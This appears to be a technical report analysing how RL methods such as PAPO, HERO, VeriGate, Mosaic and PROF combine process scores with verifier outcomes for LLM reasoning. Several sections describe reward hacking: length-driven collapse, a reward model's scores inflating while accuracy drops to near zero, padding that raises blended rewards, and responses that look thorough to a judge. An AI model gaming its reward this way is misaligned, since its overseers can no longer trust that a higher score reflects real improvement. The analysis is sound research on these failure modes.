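On OlympiadBench, standardizing the two rewards separately over the whole group provides 3.3 of the 5 points that PAPO gains. Multiplying the rewards and standardizing the product once scored 46.7%, which is almost no gain.

The remaining 1.7 points must come from mixed groups, since the two versions are identical when every response is correct. Suppose 4 of 8 responses are correct, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. Under PAPO, the process advantages of a response scoring 1 and the one scoring 0.5 differ by 2.31. Standardizing over the whole group reduces this difference to 1.08, because the four incorrect responses' zeros account for most of the spread. The process term then mostly repeats the outcome advantage.

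The whole-group version passes the order test more reliably. An incorrect response has the lowest possible score, so its process advantage never exceeds that of a correct one, and correct responses rank higher at every group size. This version's lower accuracy suggests that a stronger signal about reasoning mattered more here than a stricter guarantee of that ranking.

PAPO also restored much of the missing training signal. Late in training, 69% of responses had zero advantage with outcome rewards alone, compared with about 44% under PAPO. Some remained at zero because a group produces nonzero advantages only if it has a mix of correct and incorrect responses, or at least two correct responses with different scores. With groups of 4, fewer groups met this condition, and 55% of responses had zero advantage. Accuracy was about 4 points lower than with groups of 8, but still higher than outcome-only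 training with groups of 8.

Tan and colleagues tested five model configurations on six benchmarks, and PAPO did better in 28 of the 30 comparisons. On OlympiadBench, it raised Qwen2.5-14B from 54.3% to 59.8% and SmolLM3-3B, a non-Qwen model, from 68.2% to 73.4%. It did worse only with the smallest Qwen model, on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond.

Tan and colleagues replaced the rubric scores with random numbers or with response length to test whether any nonzero advantage would have helped once so many groups no longer provided a training signal. The table gives OlympiadBench accuracy in a matched set of runs, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

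| Signal added to the outcome advantage | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Rubric score, correct responses only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random score with three levels, correct responses only | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Random score with five levels, correct responses only | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Response length, correct responses only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Response length, all responses | 43.1% | 1.7% |

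Random scores did worse than no scores, so the gain depends on what the rubric measures. A bad scorer can make results worse because PAPO turns meaningless score differences into full-size advantages.

The two length experiments are the most direct test of separating correct from incorrect responses. The signal is equally crude in both. The model collapsed when the signal applied to every response. Restricting it to correct responses prevented the collapse, but accuracy still fell, ending at 40.5%.

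Length may still explain a little of PAPO's success, since rewarding length helped briefly. PAPO's responses grew to about 4,600 tokens by the end of training, although accuracy rose too. On OlympiadBench problems that both models solved, 47.7% of PAPO's responses contained an explicit verification step, compared with 22.7% after outcome-only training. Checking a solution by substituting it back into the equation is useful, but it also makes a response look thorough to a judge.

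Three people checked the judge on 500 responses from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, and its score matched their majority verdict 91.2% of the time. For the 332 responses with correct answers, the only ones that PAPO scores, agreement was 94.6% and hardly varied with response length. These results suggest that the judge is reliable at the start of training, but a trained model could still produce responses that the judge overrates. Only 11 of the 332 responses received a score of 0, too few to show much about how well the judge detects serious flaws.

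Tan and colleagues raised OlympiadBench accuracy from 51.3% to 54.7% by replacing the 20-billion-parameter judge with a 120-billion-parameter one and the three-level rubric with a five-level one. They made both changes at once, so either could be responsible for the gain.

### HERO's two bands

PAPO provides no training signal when every response is incorrect. HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) ranks incorrect responses as well as correct ones. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) use AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that gives a whole solution one number with no fixed range. Such models learn from pairs in which one response is better than the other, so the score reflects the likely correctness of the answer as much as the quality of the steps.

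For each group, HERO splits the responses by the verifier's verdict. Within each part it finds a response's position between the lowest score and the highest:

position = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The position runs from 0 to 1, and HERO converts it into a reward:

incorrect responses: reward = −α + 2α × position

correct responses: reward = 1 − β + 2β × position

Incorrect responses therefore get rewards between −α and +α, and correct ones get rewards between 1 − β and 1 + β. The two ranges are separate only if α + β < 1, but the paper's definition allows each parameter to be as large as 1. If both were 0.6, an incorrect response could get 0.6 while a correct one got 0.4. Tao and colleagues used values between 0.05 and 0.2, so HERO passes the order test in their experiments.

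Suppose α = β = 0.05 and 2 of 8 responses are correct. The correct responses get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05. If the incorrect ones have positions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, their rewards range from −0.05 to +0.05. After standardization, the advantages differ only slightly from those under the verifier alone. The correct responses have advantages of +1.61 and +1.84, compared with +1.73 under the verifier alone, and the incorrect ones range from −0.68 to −0.45, compared with −0.58.

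With equal bands, HERO passes the sign test in every mixed group if α is at most 1/(2(G − 1)), which is 0.071 for groups of 8 and 0.033 for groups of 16. This limit was also calculated for this report. Tao and colleagues used α = 0.1 when the training data included hard-to-verify problems. At that value, a group of 8 fails the test if the only correct response gets 0.9, one incorrect response gets 0.1 and the other six get −0.1. The mean is 0.05, so the incorrect response that gets 0.1 has an advantage of +0.15 after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

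Narrow bands don't guarantee the best policy either. If one style of solution always scores at the top of its band and another always at the bottom, the first earns an extra 2α. At α = 0.05, this extra reward can make up for being 10 percentage points less accurate.

When a group's responses are all correct or all incorrect, the width of the band doesn't affect the advantages, because group standardization cancels it, just as it cancels the weight in a blended reward. If every response is incorrect, HERO gives the same advantages as GRPO would with the reward model in place of the verifier. The bands therefore constrain the reward model only in groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses.

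### A weight that may cancel

HERO also multiplies by a weight for each prompt, to emphasize problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − average σ)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the raw scores for the prompt. In the experiments, w_min was 0.4, w_max was 3 and k was 6. A prompt with average σ gets a weight of 1.7, and one with σ 0.5 above average gets about 2.9.

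*Hybrid Reinforcement* introduces this weight as "advantage reweighting", but its formula multiplies the reward by w. Every response to a prompt has the same w, so group standardization cancels it. The weight would have an effect if it multiplied the advantage after standardization, or if the algorithm skipped the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

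Tao and colleagues describe their algorithm as GRPO and report that the weight raised average accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on tests with easily checked answers and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. Either their code applies the weight differently from the formula, or the gains come from variation between runs. Anyone who reimplements HERO should apply the weight to the advantage. This would also reduce the influence of uniform groups whose responses get nearly equal scores from the reward model. Standardization otherwise magnifies the tiny differences between those scores.

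### Experiments with HERO

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. One set had answers that were easy to verify, another had answers that were hard to verify, and the third was an equal mix. They tested each model on four benchmarks with easy-to-verify answers and two with hard-to-verify answers. For those two, GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference.

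| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Easy to verify | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to verify | Hard to verify | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | Easy to verify | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to verify | Hard to verify | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to verify | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to verify | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

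HERO has the highest average in every row. Its lead over the verifier alone is largest, at 9.4 points, on the easy benchmarks after training on hard-to-verify problems, where the verifier alone left the model slightly below its starting accuracy of 48.2%. The reward model's column needs some caution because its results on all four easy benchmarks are identical to the last digit for the hard and mixed training sets, which looks like a copying error.

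A second model, OctoThinker-8B, started at a much lower accuracy and gained less. After training on easy-to-verify problems, it scored 40.1% on the easy-to-verify tests with HERO and 37.6% with the verifier alone.

A simple weighted sum of the verifier's result and the reward model's score performed worse than HERO. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the verifier, it scored between 55.9% and 58.7% on the easy tests. The comparison may overstate HERO's advantage, because AceMath's scores can exceed 30 during training. If the sum used those scores without rescaling, the verifier's reward of 0 or 1 would have had little effect on the total, even at a weight of 0.9.

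The best width for the bands depended on the training problems.

| α | Easy training problems, easy tests | Easy training problems, HardVerify-Math | Mixed training problems, easy tests | Mixed training problems, HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.0% | 73.2% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| 0.1 | 60.3% | 69.8% | 58.8% | 71.4% |
| 0.2 | 59.4% | 68.6% | 58.1% | 69.6% |

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) suggest in the conference version of *Hybrid Reinforcement* that wider bands help when many groups are uniform, because they create more variation within those groups. This can't be the reason under standard GRPO, since the width cancels in uniform groups. Any effect would have to come from mixed groups, where a wider band gives the reward model's scores more influence.

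Replacing the reward model with a 72-billion-parameter model changed little. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on the easy tests and fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on HardVerify-Math, a difference of four or five problems. Tao and colleagues conclude that HERO does not need a large reward model. A larger judge did help PAPO, perhaps because it reads a reference solution and PAPO gives the judge's scores full weight in mixed groups.

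In training groups with both correct and incorrect responses, the 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked a randomly chosen correct response above an incorrect one 79% of the time on average. In 13.7% of these groups, it did little better or worse than chance. But HERO already uses the verifier's result to separate correct from incorrect responses. It needs the reward model to rank responses soundly within each band, which these figures do not measure.

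### Right answers that the verifier rejects

Every method so far relies on the verifier to separate correct responses from incorrect ones, but a strict checker can mark correct answers as incorrect. Tao and colleagues measured this on HardVerify-Math, using 750 responses from three models.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules (math_reward in the verl library) | 10.1% | 0.3% |
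| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| Math-Verify as adapted in verl | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained as a verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, score of at least 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rejected answers often differ from the reference answer only in form. The strict rules rejected the correct function, f(x) = 2x, because the response put it in a box. Math-Verify rejected a correct list of integers because it gave −2 to 2 before 10 to 14 instead of after. Even the best set of rules rejected almost a third of the correct answers. These rates are far worse than on ordinary problems because the benchmark consists of answers chosen because they are hard to check.

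One argument for HERO is that the reward model accepts many of the answers that rules reject. If the verifier rejects a correct answer, that answer is still scored in the band for incorrect responses, but a good reward model should place it near the top of that band. How much this helps depends on the other responses in the group.

The incorrect band helps very little in a mixed group. In the example with 2 accepted responses out of 8, the response at the top of the band has an advantage of −0.45 instead of −0.58. If its answer is right, its advantage should have been about +1.7, like that of the accepted responses. The band recovers about 6% of the difference between −0.58 and +1.7, and training still makes the response less likely. If the accepted and rejected answers differ only in notation, the model mostly learns to use the notation that the verifier accepts.

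When the verifier rejects every response, the reward model can fully correct the rejection of a right answer. If that answer scores well above seven others that all score the same, it gets an advantage of +2.65. This case may be fairly common, because Xin found that verifier errors on the same prompt tend to occur together. But a wrong answer that the reward model overrates gets the same +2.65, and at a threshold of 1 the reward model accepts nearly half of all wrong answers.

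Relying on the reward model can reduce accuracy on this kind of data. When it was the only source of reward and the training problems were hard to verify, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and nearly zero by step 150. When the training problems were easy to verify, accuracy stayed near 80%. HERO did not show this collapse, even though its advantages match those of the reward model in every group where the verifier rejects all responses. Groups with both accepted and rejected responses may have supplied enough correction.

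The accuracy results give only weak evidence that HERO improves by recovering correct answers that the verifier rejected. Its best result on the hard-to-verify tests was 66.3%, after training on problems whose answers the verifier handles well, compared with 56.5% after training on hard-to-verify problems. Tao and colleagues explain that the verifier rarely accepts answers to the hard-to-verify problems, so the responses in many groups all get the same verdict and the training signal is weaker. This training data is also ambiguous because they built it by generating solutions and keeping problems whose answers failed the verifier, which would include problems the model got wrong.

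Improving the verifier is a more direct remedy. Tao and colleagues also ran training without a reward model, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge whether each answer matched the reference. After training on easy-to-verify problems, this approach scored 62.5% on the hard-to-verify tests, compared with 57.1% for the rule-based verifier and 66.3% for HERO. With mixed training problems, it scored 63.3%, less than a point below HERO trained on the same mix.

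PAPO depends on the verifier even more than HERO does, because a rejected response gets no process score and can only be penalized. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk by using a language model to check answers as a fallback to rule-based checking. Tao and colleagues list HERO's dependence on the verifier as a limitation, since an unreliable verifier puts responses in the wrong band before the reward model affects their scores.

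## Using the outcome reward to switch process scores on and off

PAPO gives process scores only to responses that the verifier accepts, so the verifier's result acts as a gate. Other methods multiply the process and outcome rewards, use the PRM only when every response is wrong, or let a process signal weaken an advantage without reversing it.

### Multiplying the two rewards

The simplest gate is a product:

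R = outcome × process score

A wrong answer earns 0 however good its reasoning looks, and a right one earns its process score. A variant keeps the outcome reward and gates only a bonus:

R = outcome + outcome × process score

The table applies both formulas to the group from the PAPO example, in which 4 of 8 responses are correct and have scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The advantages come from ordinary group standardization.

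| Response | Product | Outcome plus gated bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score 1 (two responses) | +1.60 | +1.37 |
| Correct, score 0.5 | +0.44 | +0.80 |
| Correct, score 0 | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Incorrect (four responses) | −0.73 | −0.94 |

Under either formula, an incorrect response never gets a positive advantage, because no response in the group has a lower reward. The bonus version also passes the order test, but the product passes it only if every correct response has a process score above zero. A correct response with a score of zero ties with the incorrect ones, as in the table. Both formulas can give a correct response a negative advantage when most of the group is correct and has higher process scores.

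When all the responses are correct, the gate has no effect, and the process score alone determines the full-size advantages, as it does with a blended reward.

Both formulas fail the optimum test. If the average process scores of the terse and elaborate styles are the same among correct responses as among all responses, the product gives the terse style 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the elaborate style 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The elaborate style would earn more than the terse style even if it were correct only 14% of the time. With the bonus formula, it would earn more at any accuracy above 38%.

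*ReCode* (2025) uses a correctness gate to train models that write code. A trained reward model rates the reasoning from 0 to 1, but the reasoning earns credit only if the program passes every test. The method, Consistency-Gated GRPO, appears to be a later version of Posterior-GRPO.

Gates can also control simpler rewards. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises rewarding the correct format only when the answer is right, since a separate format reward can rise while accuracy stays at zero. Verma also describes a search agent whose reward was the sum of five parts, including the overlap between its answer and the retrieved text. Each part counted even when the answer was wrong, so the model could raise its reward in several ways without answering correctly.

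### Why the product barely helped in PAPO's experiments

Tan and colleagues used the product of the outcome reward and the rubric score as a baseline for PAPO. It prevented the collapse they saw with rubric scores alone, because a response that ended in an unrelated exercise earned nothing. Responses grew only to about 1,700 tokens. But peak accuracy on OlympiadBench was only 46.7%, compared with 46.3% for outcome rewards alone, a difference of about three problems out of 674. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 80.2% with either reward. The product did slightly better on AIME 2024 and slightly worse on AIME 2025.

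Tan and colleagues give two explanations for the lack of improvement. One is that groups of correct responses with similar scores still produce almost no signal. This is true only if the scores are identical, since standardization magnifies small differences. The explanation also can't account for why PAPO did better, because PAPO and the product give the same advantages when every response is correct.

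The other explanation is that in mixed groups, the difference between right and wrong answers outweighs differences in reasoning. This fits the comparison with PAPO, which keeps larger differences among correct responses in mixed groups.

However, it doesn't explain the 49.6% that Tan and colleagues got by standardizing process scores over the whole group and adding them to the outcome advantage. That version counts wrong answers as 0, so its process advantage equals the product's entire advantage. The two methods therefore separate good and bad reasoning by the same amount, and differ only in the added outcome advantage. This widens the gap between right and wrong answers and gives mixed groups more influence relative to all-correct ones. Either effect, or variation between runs, could account for the extra 2.9 points.

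### Grading correct solutions in SCOPE-RL

*SCOPE-RL* trains in two stages and uses a multiplicative gate with a more detailed score in the second. The first stage splits hard problems into sub-questions with checkable answers, and rewards the model for each one it answers correctly until its first mistake. This makes correct solutions more common before the second stage, in which wrong answers receive no reward. Average accuracy was 66.4% when the stages were run in sequence and 61.0% when both kinds of reward were mixed in a single stage.

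In the second stage, a language model labels each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, a needless reversal or an error. Mechanical steps are correct but routine, such as expanding an expression. The reward for a correct solution with N steps is

R = useful share × penalties × 1/(1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

Each of the four penalties is a factor of the form 1 − λ × (share of steps with a given label). The weight λ is 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversals and 0.40 for errors.

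Suppose one correct solution has 10 steps, 8 useful and 2 mechanical. Its reward is 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.455 = 0.36. Another has 5 steps, 4 useful and 1 an error, so its reward is 0.8 × 0.92 × 0.527 = 0.39. The flawed solution gets a higher reward because it is shorter. If these were the only two kinds of response in an all-correct group, training would make the flawed kind more likely.

*SCOPE-RL* includes a formula for how much of a group's reward variance comes from the score. If a fraction p of responses is correct, and the scores of correct responses have mean μ and variance ν, the variance of the reward is

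pν + p(1 − p)μ²

The second term comes from the difference between right and wrong answers. With μ = 0.4, ν = 0.01 and half the responses correct, it accounts for 89% of the variance. When all responses are correct, the term is zero and all the variance comes from the process score.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B and two collections of mathematics problems. The outcome-only runs had the same training budget as both stages combined. A language model other than the one that supplied the training labels measured the share of useful steps.

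| Training problems | Method | Average accuracy | Useful steps | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | Outcome only | 55.8% | 56.8% | 6,936 |
| DAPO-Math | First stage | 65.9% | 60.7% | 6,948 |
| DAPO-Math | Both stages | 66.4% | 64.5% | 5,815 |
| Big-Math | Outcome only | 53.6% | 59.7% | 8,228 |
| Big-Math | First stage | 62.4% | 61.9% | 6,245 |
| Big-Math | Both stages | 64.8% | 66.5% | 5,994 |

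Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first stage, which doesn't use process scores. The gated score mainly made solutions shorter and more direct. Mathematicians compared 200 pairs of correct solutions and in 141 of them preferred the full method's solution to the outcome-only one, but that comparison also includes the effect of the first stage.

The gate alone did not protect accuracy. The second stage started from a model that averaged 65.9%, and accuracy fell below that in all four of these runs, even though wrong answers received no reward. It fell to 58.8% when the reward left out the useful share, 60.9% without the penalties, 63.3% without the length factor, and 64.0% when one score for the whole solution replaced the step labels. The run without the useful share also had the shortest responses, at 4,281 tokens. In that run at least, pressure to be brief may have removed reasoning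 that the model needed on harder problems.

Even the full reward may have reduced the variety of solutions. With 128 attempts per problem on one half of AIME 2025, the model solved 14 of 15 problems at least once after the first stage but only 12 after the second. On the other half the number fell from 14 to 13, and on AIME 2024 it stayed the same. These differences are small, but in the BSR experiments, rewarding the best successes also reduced the number of tasks solved at least once.

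### Using the PRM only when every response is wrong

VeriGate reverses the multiplicative gate, using the PRM where the product gives no signal:

- **Mixed group:** every token gets the ordinary GRPO advantage, based on the verifier alone.
- **All responses incorrect:** each token gets an advantage based on the PRM's scores for its own step and all later steps in the response.
- **All responses correct:** every advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

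When every response in a group is incorrect, Agrawal and colleagues take each step and add up the scores from that step to the end of the response. They then standardize these sums over all steps in the group. For example, if the group has two responses with three steps each, they standardize six sums together.

| Response | Quantity | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
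| A | Sum from this step on | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A | Advantage | +1.90 | +0.39 | −0.95 |
| B | PRM score | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | Sum from this step on | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | Advantage | +0.22 | −0.61 | −0.95 |

Training makes the opening of response A more likely, even though the verifier rejected the response, and makes its last step less likely. The opening of B also gets a small positive advantage, partly because the sum for an early step includes more later scores.

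In every mixed group, VeriGate's advantages are the same as GRPO's, so it passes the order and sign tests but doesn't help assign credit to individual steps. For example, if one response in a group of 8 is correct, the gate turns the PRM off, and every token of the other seven gets an advantage of −0.38. VeriGate also never penalizes correct responses with flawed reasoning when the whole group is correct, because Agrawal and colleagues regard such problems as already solved.

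The gate protects the best policy less well on harder problems. On moderately hard problems, a model that uses the terse and elaborate styles will almost never produce an all-incorrect group of 8, so the PRM's preference for elaborate solutions has little influence. On a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, about 92% of groups are all incorrect, and the PRM determines the advantages in those groups. Its scores are also least reliable on problems this hard.

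### How much VeriGate's gate helps

Agrawal and colleagues tested the gate by adding it to a method that uses the PRM's score as the only reward and by removing it from VeriGate. The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model after training on MATH.

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.8% | 15.1% | 71.1% | 15.3% |
| Dr. GRPO | 44.4% | 15.7% | 71.8% | 15.5% |
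| PRM score as the reward | 14.2% | 3.6% | 31.2% | 5.0% |
| PRM score as the reward, with gate | 39.6% | 25.3% | 71.0% | 15.5% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 34.0% | 7.2% | 67.7% | 10.4% |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 38.4% | 21.7% | 70.9% | 13.6% |
| VeriGate | 41.6% | 27.7% | 72.1% | 15.5% |

The gate prevents damage to accuracy. On MATH-500, it raises accuracy by 25.4 points when the PRM scores whole responses and by 7.6 points when the PRM scores steps.

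The evidence that the PRM adds something beyond the verifier is weaker. VeriGate beats GRPO on MATH-500 by 1.8 points, or nine problems. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, scores 2.8 points higher than VeriGate. The two methods could work together, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test the combination.

Two-thirds of the reported average improvement of about 20% comes from AMC. The figure is the mean of the relative gains over GRPO on six benchmarks: 0% on AIME 2024, 84% on AMC, 1% on GSM8K, 5% on MATH-500, 35% on MinervaMath and 1% on OlympiadBench. VeriGate's average accuracy was 27.8%, 3.0 points higher than GRPO's 24.8%. Dr. GRPO averaged 26.6%, and would have been ahead of VeriGate without AMC.

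For the 7-billion-parameter model, the reported 12% improvement depends heavily on AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 10.0%. That is one more problem out of 30, but it counts as a 50% relative gain. Average accuracy over the six benchmarks rose by 1.6 points.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared VeriGate with TreeRPO, which estimates the value of each step by sampling several continuations from it. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the starting model, VeriGate averaged 39.8% across three benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for TreeRPO. VeriGate scored higher on AIME 2024 and MinervaMath but slightly lower on MATH-500.

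### Limiting the direction of a correction

A gate can also act on each advantage separately. *Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. One attempt may span several sessions, because the agent may summarize its work when it runs out of space or hand part of the task to a subagent. Ordinary GRPO would give all of these sessions the same advantage.

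Mosaic adds a local score for each session except the last. The score measures how much the session raised the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer. If the average log-probability per token of that answer rises from −2.0 to −1.5, the raw score is +0.5. Mosaic then standardizes the scores within each group, separately for each type of session. This signal does not come from a PRM, but it raises the same problem of combining an imperfect local score with a verified outcome. The advantage of a session is

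A = advantage of the whole attempt + 0.1 × local score

Two gates restrict the local score:

- If the correction has the opposite sign to the attempt's advantage and is larger, Mosaic removes it.
- If every attempt in the group failed and the attempt's own advantage is approximately zero, Mosaic removes positive scores and keeps negative ones.

Suppose 7 of 8 attempts are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of +0.38. A local score of −2 lowers a session's advantage by 0.20, to +0.18, and a score of −3.7 lowers it to about +0.01. At −4, the correction would make the advantage negative, so Mosaic removes the correction and the advantage returns to +0.38. A very bad local score therefore has no effect, even though a slightly better one almost cancels the advantage. The tanh rule of Yuan and colleagues avoids this jump by shrinking the advantage smoothly towards zero.

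With a weight of 0.1, such cases should be rare in mixed groups because a standardized score of −4 is unusual. The gate matters more in uniform groups, where the attempt's own advantage is small or zero.

In a mixed group, Mosaic also multiplies the advantage of the whole attempt by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2 that depends on how many sessions the attempt used. The factor is larger for successes that used fewer sessions. It is smaller for failures that used more sessions, which reduces the penalty for continuing to search. Because the factor is always positive, it never changes the sign of an advantage. In a group with 2 successes out of 8 attempts, the successes' advantage of +1.73 can become anything from +1.39 to +2.08, and the failures' advantage of −0.58 can become anything from −0.69 to −0.46.

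Preserving these signs doesn't guarantee the best policy. Suppose a method used the same factors for process scores, so that high scores multiplied positive advantages by 1.2 and negative ones by 0.8, and low scores did the opposite. If the model used the terse and elaborate styles equally often, correct responses in a large group would have an advantage of +0.90 and incorrect ones −1.11 before scaling. After scaling, the average advantage would be +0.10 for the elaborate style and −0.10 for the terse style. Training would therefore favour the less accurate elaborate style, even though no advantage had changed sign.

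Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 search tasks with groups of 8, then tested it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online.

| Training method | Accuracy with summaries | Accuracy with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| GRPO on single-session attempts | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Same advantage for every session | 35.3% | 31.4% |
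| Mosaic | 38.9% | 32.5% |

Mosaic's lead is fairly large when the agent summarizes its work. With subagents, the agent trained with Mosaic answered only about seven more questions than the one trained by ordinary GRPO on single sessions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the local score is less accurate with subagents because a subagent's result can affect several later sessions.

In the paper's ablations, adjusting for session count and using local scores each improve on giving every session the same advantage. No ablation removes either gate, so the results don't show how much the gates contribute.

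### Opposite rules for groups with no correct response

When every response fails, VeriGate uses its process signal to reinforce the better steps and penalize the worse ones, both at full size. Mosaic also uses its process signal in this case, but it never gives a failed attempt's session a positive advantage.

| Method | Mixed group | All incorrect | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the rewards | Score affects correct responses | No signal | Score alone sets full-size advantages |
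| VeriGate | Verifier alone | Step scores raise or lower probabilities | No signal |
| Mosaic | Small corrections that cannot reverse a sign | Small penalties only | Small corrections in either direction |

For example, suppose four sessions in an all-failed group have standardized local scores of +1.5, +0.3, −0.6 and −1.2, and the attempts' own advantages are zero. Mosaic gives the sessions advantages of 0, 0, −0.06 and −0.12. A method similar to VeriGate's, which standardizes the scores without Mosaic's gate or weight, would use the four standardized scores as the advantages.

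VeriGate's rule can reinforce convincing mistakes, such as the wrong solution to the four-number problem. If the model keeps failing the problem, no group contains both right and wrong answers, so the verifier cannot correct the mistake.

Mosaic's rule avoids this, but it also discards evidence of progress. A session that finds a crucial fact in a failed attempt gets no positive credit, even if its local score is high. Penalties alone also give little control over what the model does instead. Suppose a model has three possible next steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and only the third is right. If a small policy-gradient update to the logits penalizes the second step, about 97% of the probability that step loses goes to the first step, which is also wrong.

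The rules also differ when the verifier rejects every answer in a group, including a correct one. VeriGate, like HERO, can still make the correct solution more likely, whereas Mosaic can only penalize it or leave its likelihood unchanged.

One experiment supports using positive signals in failed groups. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the small model only on MATH problems that it had entirely failed, it scored 35.0% on MATH-500 and 22.9% on AMC with VeriGate, compared with 20.0% and 7.2% with outcome rewards alone. The model still solved almost none of the hard problems, so the process scores seem to have improved or preserved its performance on easier ones. Agrawal and colleagues did not try keeping only the penalties, which would have tested Mosaic's rule directly.

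## Filtering responses whose process score and outcome disagree

Every method described so far uses the process score to compute the advantage of at least some responses. PROF (Process Consistency Filter), which Ye and colleagues published in September 2025 and later revised, uses the score only to choose which responses to train on. The reward for those responses comes only from the verifier.

### How PROF selects responses

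For each prompt, PROF does the following:

1. The model samples n responses, more than the m that training will use. In the main experiments, n is 8 and m is 4.
2. The verifier marks each final answer, and a PRM scores each step. A response's process score is the mean of its step scores, with an adjustment for the number of steps.
3. PROF ranks the correct responses and the incorrect responses separately.
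4. It keeps the correct responses with the highest scores and the incorrect ones with the lowest, taking as close to half of each as the sample allows.
5. GRPO trains on the m kept responses, using outcome rewards only.

This version is PROF-BOTH. A variant, PROF-POS, uses the scores only for correct responses and picks the incorrect ones at random.

Suppose that 3 of 8 responses are correct. The table compares ordinary GRPO on all eight with PROF-BOTH.

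| Response | Process score | Advantage without filtering | Advantage with PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct A | 0.90 | +1.29 | +1 |
| Correct B | 0.70 | +1.29 | +1 |
| Correct C | 0.40 | +1.29 | dropped |
| Incorrect D | 0.74 | −0.77 | dropped |
| Incorrect E | 0.60 | −0.77 | dropped |
| Incorrect F | 0.50 | −0.77 | dropped |
| Incorrect G | 0.35 | −0.77 | −1 |
| Incorrect H | 0.20 | −0.77 | −1 |

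Response C may have reached its answer through bad reasoning. PAPO could give such a response a negative advantage, but PROF only removes it from the group. PROF-BOTH also removes D, which has about the same process score as the wrong solution to the four-number problem, so a convincing wrong solution doesn't get the penalty it would get under ordinary GRPO. Under PROF-POS, D would have a 40% chance of staying in the group and getting −1.

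Balancing correct and incorrect responses has a separate purpose, which is to keep the variance of the rewards high. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, without a KL term, the size of a GRPO update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's raw rewards. With two possible rewards, that standard deviation is largest when half the responses are correct. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) found that choosing responses to maximize the variance of their rewards worked better than choosing them at random or taking those with the highest rewards.

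When only one or two of the eight responses are correct, PROF keeps every correct one, whatever its process score. On hard problems, the filter therefore cannot remove a response that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

### Why the score is hard to exploit

Under PROF, no process score can give an incorrect response a positive advantage. Padding can raise a blended reward, but under PROF it can at best help a wrong solution avoid a penalty. The PRM also has no influence when the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong. If all eight responses are wrong, the four that PROF keeps are wrong too, so every advantage is zero, whereas a blended reward or HERO can still produce nonzero advantages.

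PROF passes the sign test in every group. It also never puts an incorrect response ahead of a correct one, but it can create ties, so it does not strictly pass the order test. In the example, C is correct and D is incorrect, but they tie because neither affects the update.

When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with PROF, its entropy fell gradually, only slightly faster than with GRPO, rather than collapsing as it did with Blend. Its responses grew longer, but not uncontrollably as they had with Blend.

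### The influence that remains

Dropping a response is the same as multiplying its advantage by zero, so the filter still changes the update. Suppose that 4 of 8 responses are correct and PROF keeps the best two. A correct response survives if at most one of the other three scores higher. A response that scores higher than 75% of the model's correct responses to that problem has an 84% chance of surviving, while one that scores higher than only 25% has a 16% chance. Over many groups, the higher-scoring kind of reasoning therefore counts about five times as much as the lower-scoring kind.

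The filter uses only the ranking of the scores, so a difference of 0.01 between two scores can have the same effect as a difference of 0.5. As the model improves, the filter keeps dropping the lower-ranked correct responses, even when most correct responses get high PRM scores.

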